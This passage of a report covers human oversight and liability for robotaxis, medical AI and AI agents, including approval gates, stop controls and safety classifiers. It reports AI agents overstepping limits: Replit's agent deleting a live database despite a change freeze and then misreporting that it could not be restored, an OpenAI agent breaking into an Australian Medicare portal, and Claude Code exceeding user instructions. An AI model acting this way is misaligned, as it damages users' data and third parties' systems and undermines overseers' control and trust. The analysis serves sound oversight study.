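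Those federal penalties were for how Cruise reported the incident, not for dragging the woman. Only the recall dealt directly with the design. Cruise settled the injured woman's claim separately, for between $8 million and $12 million according to press reports. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving defines the remote role. The law does not require a driver, but it does require a natural person to act as technical supervisor and be able to intervene in an emergency, according to the German law firm Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*.

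According to the statute as quoted by Fischer (2025), a car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line, must put itself into a minimal risk condition and propose manoeuvres to the supervisor. The supervisor must assess the proposal and may approve a manoeuvre only if the car's data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger traffic. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously, but must switch off the automated driving when the car signals that this is necessary, act on fault warnings, and contact the passengers after a fallback stop. The car must refuse an instruction that would endanger people.

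A separate regulation, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), adds detail to these duties. In its comments on the draft, *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022), the technology industry association Bitkom objected that even people who merely supported the supervisor would need a technical or academic qualification. It argued that this would make hiring harder without making the cars safer. The objection has some force, since an engineering degree does little to prepare someone for tasks such as recognising a school bus.

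German law requires the vehicle's keeper, usually the fleet company, to ensure that someone carries out the supervision. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observe in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that the law puts responsibility mainly on keepers rather than drivers, and that a private owner could hardly fulfil the duties. A research paper for the German parliament (Bundestag, 2026) also treats the supervisor as a new party who can be held liable, and a careless supervisor may be liable for the harm under general negligence law. Germany permits remote driving under separate trial rules, which treat the person at the controls as the driver.

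### Britain's licensed operator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the term "no-user-in-charge" for a journey with no responsible driver. On these journeys, a licensed organisation, the operator, has general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. That could mean noticing that a car has stopped in a live lane, talking to the passengers and getting the car moved. The operator does not need to have someone watching every car.

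The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, and the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Regulators can fine an operator or order it to correct a failing. The Act also makes withholding certain safety information a crime, so an operator that reported a crash as Cruise did could be prosecuted. Licensing a company makes it harder for the company to present a staffing problem as one worker's mistake. The German approach ensures that a qualified person has the authority to act, but that person is also easier to blame.

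### When a remote worker may still take the blame

A remote worker controls very little compared with a driver, who at least chooses when to set off and can see the road. The company decides how many cars each remote worker serves, what the screen shows and what the car does while it waits. In common-law countries, an employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, so an injured road worker would normally sue the company. Outsourcing complicates this because the companies involved may dispute which of them was responsible for a worker's training. Cruise's remote staff were contractors, and Waymo's Philippine staff work through outside vendors.

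Remote workers are most at risk of personal liability when they drive the vehicle themselves, as Tesla's staff occasionally may, or when they approve a manoeuvre that the screen clearly showed to be dangerous. Working drunk could also lead to personal liability, or even prosecution. Employers can also discipline or dismiss workers. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, and May Mobility dismisses people whose errors persist.

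An investigator should look at the conditions the company set before blaming the worker. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's session recordings identify the individual user, so an investigator could use them to find a careless answer or to clear a worker who received a poor image.

Cruise's preparations for its NHTSA meeting show how easily blame can shift to remote staff. According to Quinn Emanuel, a manager planned to say that Remote Assistance had characterised the crash as a minor collision, for which pulling over was the permitted response. On Koopman's timeline, however, the car was already pulling over when the remote staff connected.

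## Clinicians who review medical AI

A radiologist checking software's reading of a brain scan usually has minutes rather than seconds and can study the same images as the software, which makes the job easier than taking over from automated driving in a moving car. Even so, clinicians miss many of the software's mistakes, partly because they have already seen its answer. If they overrule the software and are wrong, a jury may judge them more harshly than if the hospital had not used it.

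### Where a clinician can step in

Before the software reads any scans, hospital staff can decide which patients and scanners it suits. A radiologist can read a scan before seeing the software's result, so that the result cannot sway that reading. The radiologist can accept or reject the result before it reaches the patient. Later, auditors can compare the results with what happened to the patients, which can reveal a pattern that nobody would notice in a single case, such as more errors on one make of scanner.

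Advisory software allows all of these checks. For example, it marks a suspected bleed, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis. Autonomous software issues the diagnosis, referral or prescription itself, so clinicians can only set its limits beforehand and check its work afterwards.

Some hospitals use AI to decide how much human attention a case gets. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, software scored mammograms, sent most to one radiologist instead of the usual two, and highlighted suspicious areas. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, and did 44% fewer readings. Clinicians can therefore do better overall with AI even if they miss some of its errors.

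### Whether clinicians catch the mistakes

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score 40 mammograms for signs of cancer, and showed them a suggested score that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right score about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time with a correct suggestion and 45.5% with a wrong one. Both groups showed automation bias, even though reading these images is their job. Almost a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Reviewers who see an error only once in several hundred cases may well do worse.

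Another experiment that year, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Unaided, they diagnosed 73% of cases correctly. A good AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but a deliberately biased one, which might diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. The researchers also showed some clinicians which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model's answer. This barely helped them spot the biased model, so explanations of this kind look like a weak safeguard.

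Clinicians may also get worse at working without the software. A 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

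This result does not prove that AI erodes doctors' skills, although the press widely reported it as proof. The study compared different patients at different times, with no control group of endoscopists who never used AI. The same doctors also did another 734 examinations with AI in the second period, which raised their workload by 74%, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before it was introduced, so something besides lost skill probably lowered their detection rate. The result is still a good reason to test clinicians without the software from time to time, because a hospital that relies on them to catch the software's errors needs to know whether they still can.

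### Utah's acne prescriptions

In a Utah pilot, doctors at first approve what an AI prescribes, but by the end the AI prescribes alone. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that the state had approved software from Nolla Health, a local company, to write first prescriptions for acne, with prices starting at $4.99 a month. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone. The software can choose only from pre-approved creams and gels, and must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

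The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) largely agree on how physicians review the software's prescriptions. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out. For up to 500 more patients, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or an escalation. But ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The state's version is safer to rely on because the state has to enforce it.

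#### What each stage can stop

Suppose a reviewing physician spots a share $c$ of the wrong prescriptions. In the first stage either physician can block one, so if they make their mistakes independently, together they stop

$$1-(1-c)^2$$

of the errors. With $c$ at 80%, an invented but generous figure, that is 96%. With $c$ at 45.5%, the success rate of the most experienced radiologists when the AI was wrong, it is 70%. If the same plausible answer from the software misleads both physicians, the second adds little.

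| Stage | Errors stopped before the prescription goes out | Errors that routine review finds later, if $c$ is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 96% | Not applicable |
| Up to 500 patients | None | 80%, within about a week |
| After that | None | 8%, within about a month |

Patients lose the most protection at the first step down, when physicians stop seeing prescriptions in advance. This may be acceptable for acne, because a week on the wrong cream usually causes sore skin at worst and a physician can still change the treatment. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug that can do serious harm with the first dose. At the second step down, routine review finds about one in 12 errors instead of most of them. It then serves mainly to estimate how often the software errs, and protection depends on patients noticing and reporting problems.

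#### When to relax the review

To move to the next stage, the company must show 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and obtain the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

A hundred patients are too few to establish much about rare harms. If the software seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would still be a one-in-20 chance of seeing no such case among the first 100. As a rule of thumb, after $n$ patients without an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about $3/n$, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The real rate is almost certainly much lower because acne creams are well understood, but the evidence for that comes from decades of experience with the drugs, not from the pilot.

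ASCO AI in Oncology reports the company's statement that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. Physicians who see the software's choice first may agree with it because it is there, so this figure doesn't show how often they would have picked the same treatment unprompted. A better test would have physicians write their own prescription before seeing the software's, and would include some deliberately wrong prescriptions in the queue to measure $c$. It would also count disagreements by severity, since missing a pregnancy matters more than choosing a gel over a cream.

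Dangerous cases need separate tests because few will turn up by chance. If one applicant in 100 has a condition that should exclude them, about five in 500 will have it. The state requires that the software miss no exclusions "across hundreds of cases" before it leaves the first stage. This requirement is sensible, but it seems inconsistent with a first stage of 100 patients.

Utah has already tightened one such test. In an earlier pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Review was due to become lighter after 250 prescriptions in total, which might have included very few prescriptions for less common drugs. Now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately. The state also removed the sedative butalbital and the heart drug flecainide from the list.

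The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to that pilot in an April letter, complaining that it had not known of the agreement beforehand. It strongly recommended suspending the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state noted in its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals.

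The state can also restore physician review after reducing it. Nolla Health must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours. Such a report pauses autonomous prescribing and sends every case back to a physician.

#### Who is liable

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla Health, makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. It also forbids the company from disclaiming liability to patients for harm that the software's outputs cause. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law that the agreement does not waive. They would have little basis for arguing that the company broke state law merely by letting software prescribe, because the agreement permits this.

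A doctor also risks liability. Every prescription goes out under the licence of a doctor who serves as the prescriber of record, and the state says the professional standards for that doctor are unchanged. The company must insure itself against malpractice claims over the AI or set aside its own money for them.

An injured patient therefore has at least two possible defendants, at least one of whom can probably pay damages. The agreement does not divide the blame between them or make either liable without fault. In the first stage, a physician who approved an obviously wrong prescription would be in much the same position as any careless doctor. From the second stage on, the prescriber of record may never have seen the prescription before the patient used it. A court could reasonably ask whether that doctor set sound rules and did the later reviews properly, but it would make little sense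 to blame them for missing the individual error.

The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that it is unclear whether the software is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Utah says in its FAQ that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority, but that does not settle whether the software needs FDA review.

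### How jurors judge doctors who overrule AI

No established line of court decisions yet shows how AI changes a malpractice case, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with mock jurors. In the earliest large experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), American adults read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as high, the doctor followed or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision.

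*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants. It also included German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judges. On the rating scale, higher numbers mean less blame.

| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
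|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Follows it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects it | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Follows it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects it | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

In the last two rows, a doctor who ignored the AI and gave the standard dose was judged no more favorably than one who gave five times as much on its advice. This contradicts lawyers' expectation that doctors would be safest giving standard care, whatever the AI advised. In 2020 the doctor who gave the standard dose was judged slightly less favorably, but in the later samples the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Doctors attracted blame most clearly when they rejected advice that matched standard care, though this penalty shrank in the American samples from 1.90 points to 0.71.

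Radiologists are more often sued for missing something than for choosing a treatment. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a case in which a radiologist missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. With no AI involved, about 56% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that half did when an AI had also missed the bleed. The AI's agreement therefore gave the radiologist little or no protection. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient, according to Bettelheim and Owens's *Docs' AI risk* (2026). For the missed cancer, the figure was 78.7% when the AI had flagged it and 63.5% when it had not.

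Participants were more forgiving when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When the researchers told them that half of the AI's flags for bleeding were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. In the version where the AI also missed the bleed, telling them how often its all-clear results were wrong lowered the share from a half to a third.

All these participants read a short summary online. They did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, and either might change a verdict. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, although what the lawyers expect a jury to do affects the settlement amount.

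### Why a warning can add to the risk

*Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. A patient's lawyer can then show the jury a mark on the exact spot that the radiologist dismissed. The cases that reach court are also unrepresentative. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software flags 90% of the bleeds and 10% of the healthy scans. It produces nine correct flags and 99 false alarms, so a radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually right. Nobody sues over a dismissed false alarm, but a patient may sue over a dismissed bleed, and jurors who don't know about the false alarms may think that only a careless doctor would ignore the software.

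Some extra blame is fair, because a flag is a reason to look again. But the radiologist's safest course may be to order further tests after every flag, which in this example means 99 unnecessary follow-ups. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine. Hospitals can reduce the pressure by measuring and recording the software's error rates on their own patients, so that a radiologist who is sued can show the jury how unreliable a flag was.

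The order in which a clinician reads a scan and sees the AI's result can also affect liability. In a study that Penn State announced in March 2026, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other they read it unaided and then again with the AI's result, and missed the bleed both times. Jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient in the first version, a gap of 22 percentage points. Reading unaided first is good practice anyway because it protects that reading from automation bias, but it takes time that hospitals often buy the software to save.

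### Developers that accept liability

When software is used without a clinician's review, no radiologist can be blamed for overruling it, and some developers have agreed to take responsibility themselves. The best-known is Digital Diagnostics, formerly IDx, whose system the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. Without a specialist looking at the images first, the software's result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months.

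The company carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for a wrong result if the clinic followed the system's label. The label requires an approved camera and limits use to adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A clinic that tests a 15-year-old, or fails to pass on a referral, remains responsible for that mistake. These conditions are like a car's operating limits, except that the clinic has to enforce some of them.

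Accepting liability also doesn't mean paying every patient whose disease the software misses. In the trial that led to its approval, the software detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease, so its developer and the FDA knew that it would miss roughly one in eight of them. A patient would probably still have to show that the product was defective or that the company had been careless, and a miss within the published error rate might not be evidence of either.

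The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure against it. Bettelheim and Owens report that in November 2026 it went further and called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The case for protection is strong when the clinician had no chance to check the result, but much weaker for advisory software, where a doctor may have ignored a correct warning without looking at the scan again. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear responsibility and another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

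Lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa have advanced bills that would license AI systems to diagnose or prescribe without human supervision, subject to audits, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. A licence would not itself compensate injured patients, so they would depend on the developer's insurance. Digital Diagnostics can offer its terms partly because its software answers one question about one disease, with an error rate that an insurer can price. A system that treats any condition would be much harder to insure on the same terms.

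## Approval and stop controls for AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is also hard to insure because it can do many kinds of work. With the right permissions, one agent can edit a company's website, pay its invoices and email its customers.

An AI agent is easier to pause than a car, which keeps moving while the driver decides. An agent about to pay an invoice can usually wait a few hours. People can also reverse many of an agent's actions, for example by restoring the earlier version of a document. But an agent is harder to watch, because it can take dozens of actions in the time a person needs to read about one. If it deletes 50 records a second and the person watching takes three seconds to notice and press stop, it will have deleted 150 records. A person is therefore most useful before a damaging action starts, at an approval gate where the agent must wait for consent.

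### Which actions need a gate

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and a person needs 15 seconds to review each one. Gating all of them takes

$$400 \times 15 = 6{,}000 \text{ seconds} = 100 \text{ minutes}$$

of somebody's day. If only four of the actions are irreversible, and only those four have gates, the review takes one minute.

The AI company Anthropic has moved its coding agent, Claude Code, toward fewer approval requests. The agent used to ask before every command and file change. This was cautious, but it meant users could not start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges. Under the alternative described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files within the project, because programmers keep earlier versions and can check or reverse the edits. Most other actions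 go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each one. By default, it blocks more than 20 kinds of action, such as mass-deleting stored data, switching off logs, and sending internal files to outsiders.

Reversibility is a good first test of whether an agent's action needs human approval, but it isn't enough. An email to a colleague can't be reversed but rarely matters. A wrong price on a shop's website takes seconds to correct, but hundreds of customers may already have paid it. The developer also has to consider who else an action affects and how soon anyone would notice a mistake.

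### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. An earlier post put the figure at 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. A better test is to plant a dangerous request and count how many users refuse it.

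Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary approval prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier had let through, so using both would have caught 943.

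The testers had no code of their own at stake and might have taken more care with their employer's database. Anthropic also sells the product, and it used these results to justify making auto mode the default for most paying users from August 2026. Its evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users can choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

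People are more likely to reject an AI agent's proposal when it gives them something to judge. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, against 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of the rejections of plans were probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people were reading the plans.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people become worse at supervising AI agents as they use them. Users have to finish a task while also checking the agent's work, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. They also lose practice at the work they are meant to check, as Bainbridge warned about industrial automation. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success when training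 the next version, hurried approvals may teach it to write smooth summaries that users check even less carefully.

This position paper draws on earlier research, and its claims are not equally well supported. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence for fatigue within a session. The case for a lasting loss of skill relies largely on studies of other tools and on self-reports, and the training loop is a hypothesis. Critics reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

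The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are useful even if their pessimism is overdone. An employer can rotate reviewers between tasks, bar people from approving actions they would benefit from, and track whether reviewers spend less and less time on each review. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance.

### When an action has the wrong label

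Gating only the four irreversible actions saves 99 minutes a day, but it relies on the other 396 really being reversible. Suppose the agent clears out an old folder. The developer has classed deletion as reversible because the company makes a backup every night, but the folder holds a contract that someone drafted this morning, after the last backup. The agent deletes it without asking, whereas a gate would have given a person 15 seconds to object. Nobody notices until someone looks for the contract, and by then the agent may have taken hundreds more actions, some of which depend on the deletion.

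Anthropic has recorded similar mistakes. In one, a user asked Claude Code to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Selective gating can still be the better choice. Let $m$ be the share of dangerous actions that the labels wrongly leave without a gate. Let $c_{\text{few}}$ be the share of gated dangerous actions that a reviewer catches when prompts are rare, and $c_{\text{all}}$ the share when every action has a gate. Selective gating catches more if

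$$(1-m)\,c_{\text{few}} > c_{\text{all}}.$$

With the 17% and 5% from Anthropic's experiment, that holds unless the labels miss more than about 70% of the dangerous actions. But the formula counts every dangerous action equally, and one mislabelled deletion of a customer database could outweigh dozens of catches. A reviewer who catches 17% is also a poor safeguard, so the operator should first remove any permissions the agent does not need.

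Gating doubtful cases takes little time. Ten times as many gates, or 40 a day, would take ten minutes. The label can also depend on the circumstances instead of the command's name. Before a command that might discard work, Claude Code's classifier now receives information on whether any of the work is unsaved, and before an upload it checks whether the destination is public or private.

### What the reviewer sees

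A reviewer who is asked only for permission to run "cleanup.py" has almost nothing to assess. A better prompt would include the fact that the program will delete 1,200 customer records from the live database and that the last backup is nine hours old. Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering several options instead of one to accept or refuse, and grouping related changes so that the reviewer can compare the versions before and after. Grouping suits edits that the agent has already made and the user can reverse, but a reviewer needs to see a deletion before it happens.

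Reviewers also need to know what they should refuse. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* describes eight tutors on a university statistics course who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The researchers attended weekly meetings, ran two workshops and collected four questionnaires. In the ninth week they added tools that let tutors filter conversations, save them, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their own reviews. They also revised the assistant's instructions based on what the tutors had written.

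The tutors liked choosing which conversations to read and discussing odd ones with each other, but they found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments changed much. They also made contradictory judgements because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. The researchers conclude that someone in charge has to decide this, because a better interface can't settle it.

The study covered only eight tutors and about three weeks on the new interface, so it cannot show which features would help elsewhere. The tutors also reviewed finished conversations instead of approving live actions, and the researchers studied how the work felt but did not measure how many errors the tutors caught. The need for a shared standard probably also applies to approving AI agents' actions, since two approvers without one may treat the same request differently.

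### Waiting, stopping and undoing

If nobody answers a prompt, the agent should normally leave the action undone and continue with work that doesn't depend on it. When the classifier blocks an action in auto mode, Claude Code looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. If it is running in the background and can't ask anyone, it exits.

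A job abandoned halfway can leave files inconsistent, so the developer should require approval before the first step. For a database migration, this means a person approves or refuses the whole migration before it starts.

A stop control must cover everything the agent has started. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude Code tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Closing the agent's window may not cancel deletions that are already in another system's queue. The operator needs a separate control that withdraws the agent's access, cancels its queued jobs and stops any other agents it has started.

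Operators must also be able to undo an agent's actions without relying on the agent. They can keep earlier versions of files, hold deleted files for a month before erasing them, and practise restoring a backup. These measures can't recall a confidential report that a stranger has already copied or a payment to a fraudster, though the bank may recover the payment.

### Two incidents

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which came out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, offers a framework for working out which control was missing when an agent causes harm. It distinguishes three layers of oversight: real-time oversight to stop a single action, systemic oversight to find patterns across many runs, and compliance oversight to enforce legal and contractual duties. At each layer, people need to receive the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority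 and skill to act, and an action that will work.

The researchers turned this into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared the formal duty of oversight, so each might leave it to the other. They did not test whether organisations that use the template suffer less harm.

#### The deleted database

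In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the American company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, and then wrongly reported that he could not restore it. Lemkin restored it himself with a rollback.

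The system lacked an approval gate where a human could have stopped destructive commands to the live database. Lemkin had the authority to forbid changes but could not enforce his freeze, because it existed only as an instruction in the conversation. The agent also had access to live data during development, so a mistake could destroy real records.

The immediate harm fell on Lemkin, who lost time and had to recover his data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, make restoring data easier and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Only the developer could build these safeguards into the product, which suggests that most of the fault lay with Replit, although a more cautious operator might have kept real data out of an experimental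 project.

#### The Medicare portal

In the second case the developer was also the operator. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a Services Australia statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health body, it turned to the portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted data.

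OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that the incident happened during internal training and evaluation. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of the company's public models. The system should have paused the agent and alerted a person after the first failed attempt, when a research task had become an attempt to obtain restricted data from somebody else's computers. Blocking the agent from entering outside systems without authorisation would have been better still, because it would not have depended on a person being available to respond.

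OpenAI had systemic oversight, but it was slow. By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, the company had recorded it internally following a review of billions of past runs. It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email almost 36 hours later. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

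Services Australia's staff had to confirm, investigate and repair the weakness, partly overnight. OpenAI apologised and promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI had built the agent and was running it, so there was no customer to share the blame, although the weakness in the portal was the government's own.

The Australian government responded to the OpenAI Medicare breach with plans for new laws. Its review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, examined the breach, reporting duties and criminal offences. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government accepted all 18 recommendations, which include considering mandatory reporting within a time limit and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence could fill a gap, because hacking laws usually depend on what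 a person intended or knew, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government wants significant penalties.

### What clicking "approve" means for liability

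The developer's contract usually places most of the risk on the customer running the agent. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms made users responsible for actions the software took on their instructions. OpenAI's terms capped its liability to individual users at the greater of $100 or what they had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A freelancer whose agent destroys a year's accounts could recover very little under such a cap, unless consumer law overrides it. Mitchell and colleagues object that developers tell users to check everything while giving them almost no means of doing it well.

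Permission settings affect how strong the evidence of consent is. A log showing the user approved a specific deletion, after a prompt that described its effect, is strong evidence. If the user instead clicked "don't ask again" three weeks earlier, they agreed to a type of command without seeing this one. Such permissions are common. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either chosen "don't ask again" for system commands or used a mode that skips the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

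A user's approval may also not cover everything an agent does to complete a task. When Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader approval than it was. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A court could likewise distinguish between approving a task and approving every method of doing it.

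Auto mode weakens the developer's argument that the user consented, because the user never sees a prompt for a harmful action that the developer's own classifier lets through. The developer can still argue that the user accepted auto mode and ignored the advice to review high-stakes changes personally. That argument is fair against a company that chose the mode after studying it, but less fair against someone who kept the default.

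The contract binds only the people who accept it, so if an agent deletes the records of the operator's customers, those customers can bring claims regardless of what the operator agreed with the developer. A seller may be able to hold the user to a purchase that nobody checked, because under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. Legislation in California also bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, and EU legislation requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

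The person who approved the agent's action is often an employee, so the claim will normally go to the employer, as it would for a robotaxi company's remote staff. The injured party's lawyers can then ask how many approval prompts the employer expected that person to review each day.

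## How courts divide fault between operator and developer

When both the operator and the developer could have prevented a crash, a jury may have to assign each a percentage of the fault. The best-documented example for a partly automated car is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when it ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

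In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims and experts the jury would hear. The order lists the agreed and disputed facts but does not settle the disputes, because a judge deciding before trial whether a claim can go ahead has to read the evidence in the claimant's favour.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

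McGee drove the 100 miles between Boca Raton and the Key Largo area two or three times a week, and had bought the car partly for that drive. Card Sound Road, near the end of the route, is a two-lane rural road with no central divider and almost no lighting. Pedestrians use it, and cars often stop at the side. Tesla's manual advised against using Autopilot's steering there, but the software allowed it.

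On such roads, Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph (72 km/h). McGee pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph (100 km/h) while Autopilot kept steering. A dashboard message warned him that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. The car hit the Tahoe 66 seconds after that message.

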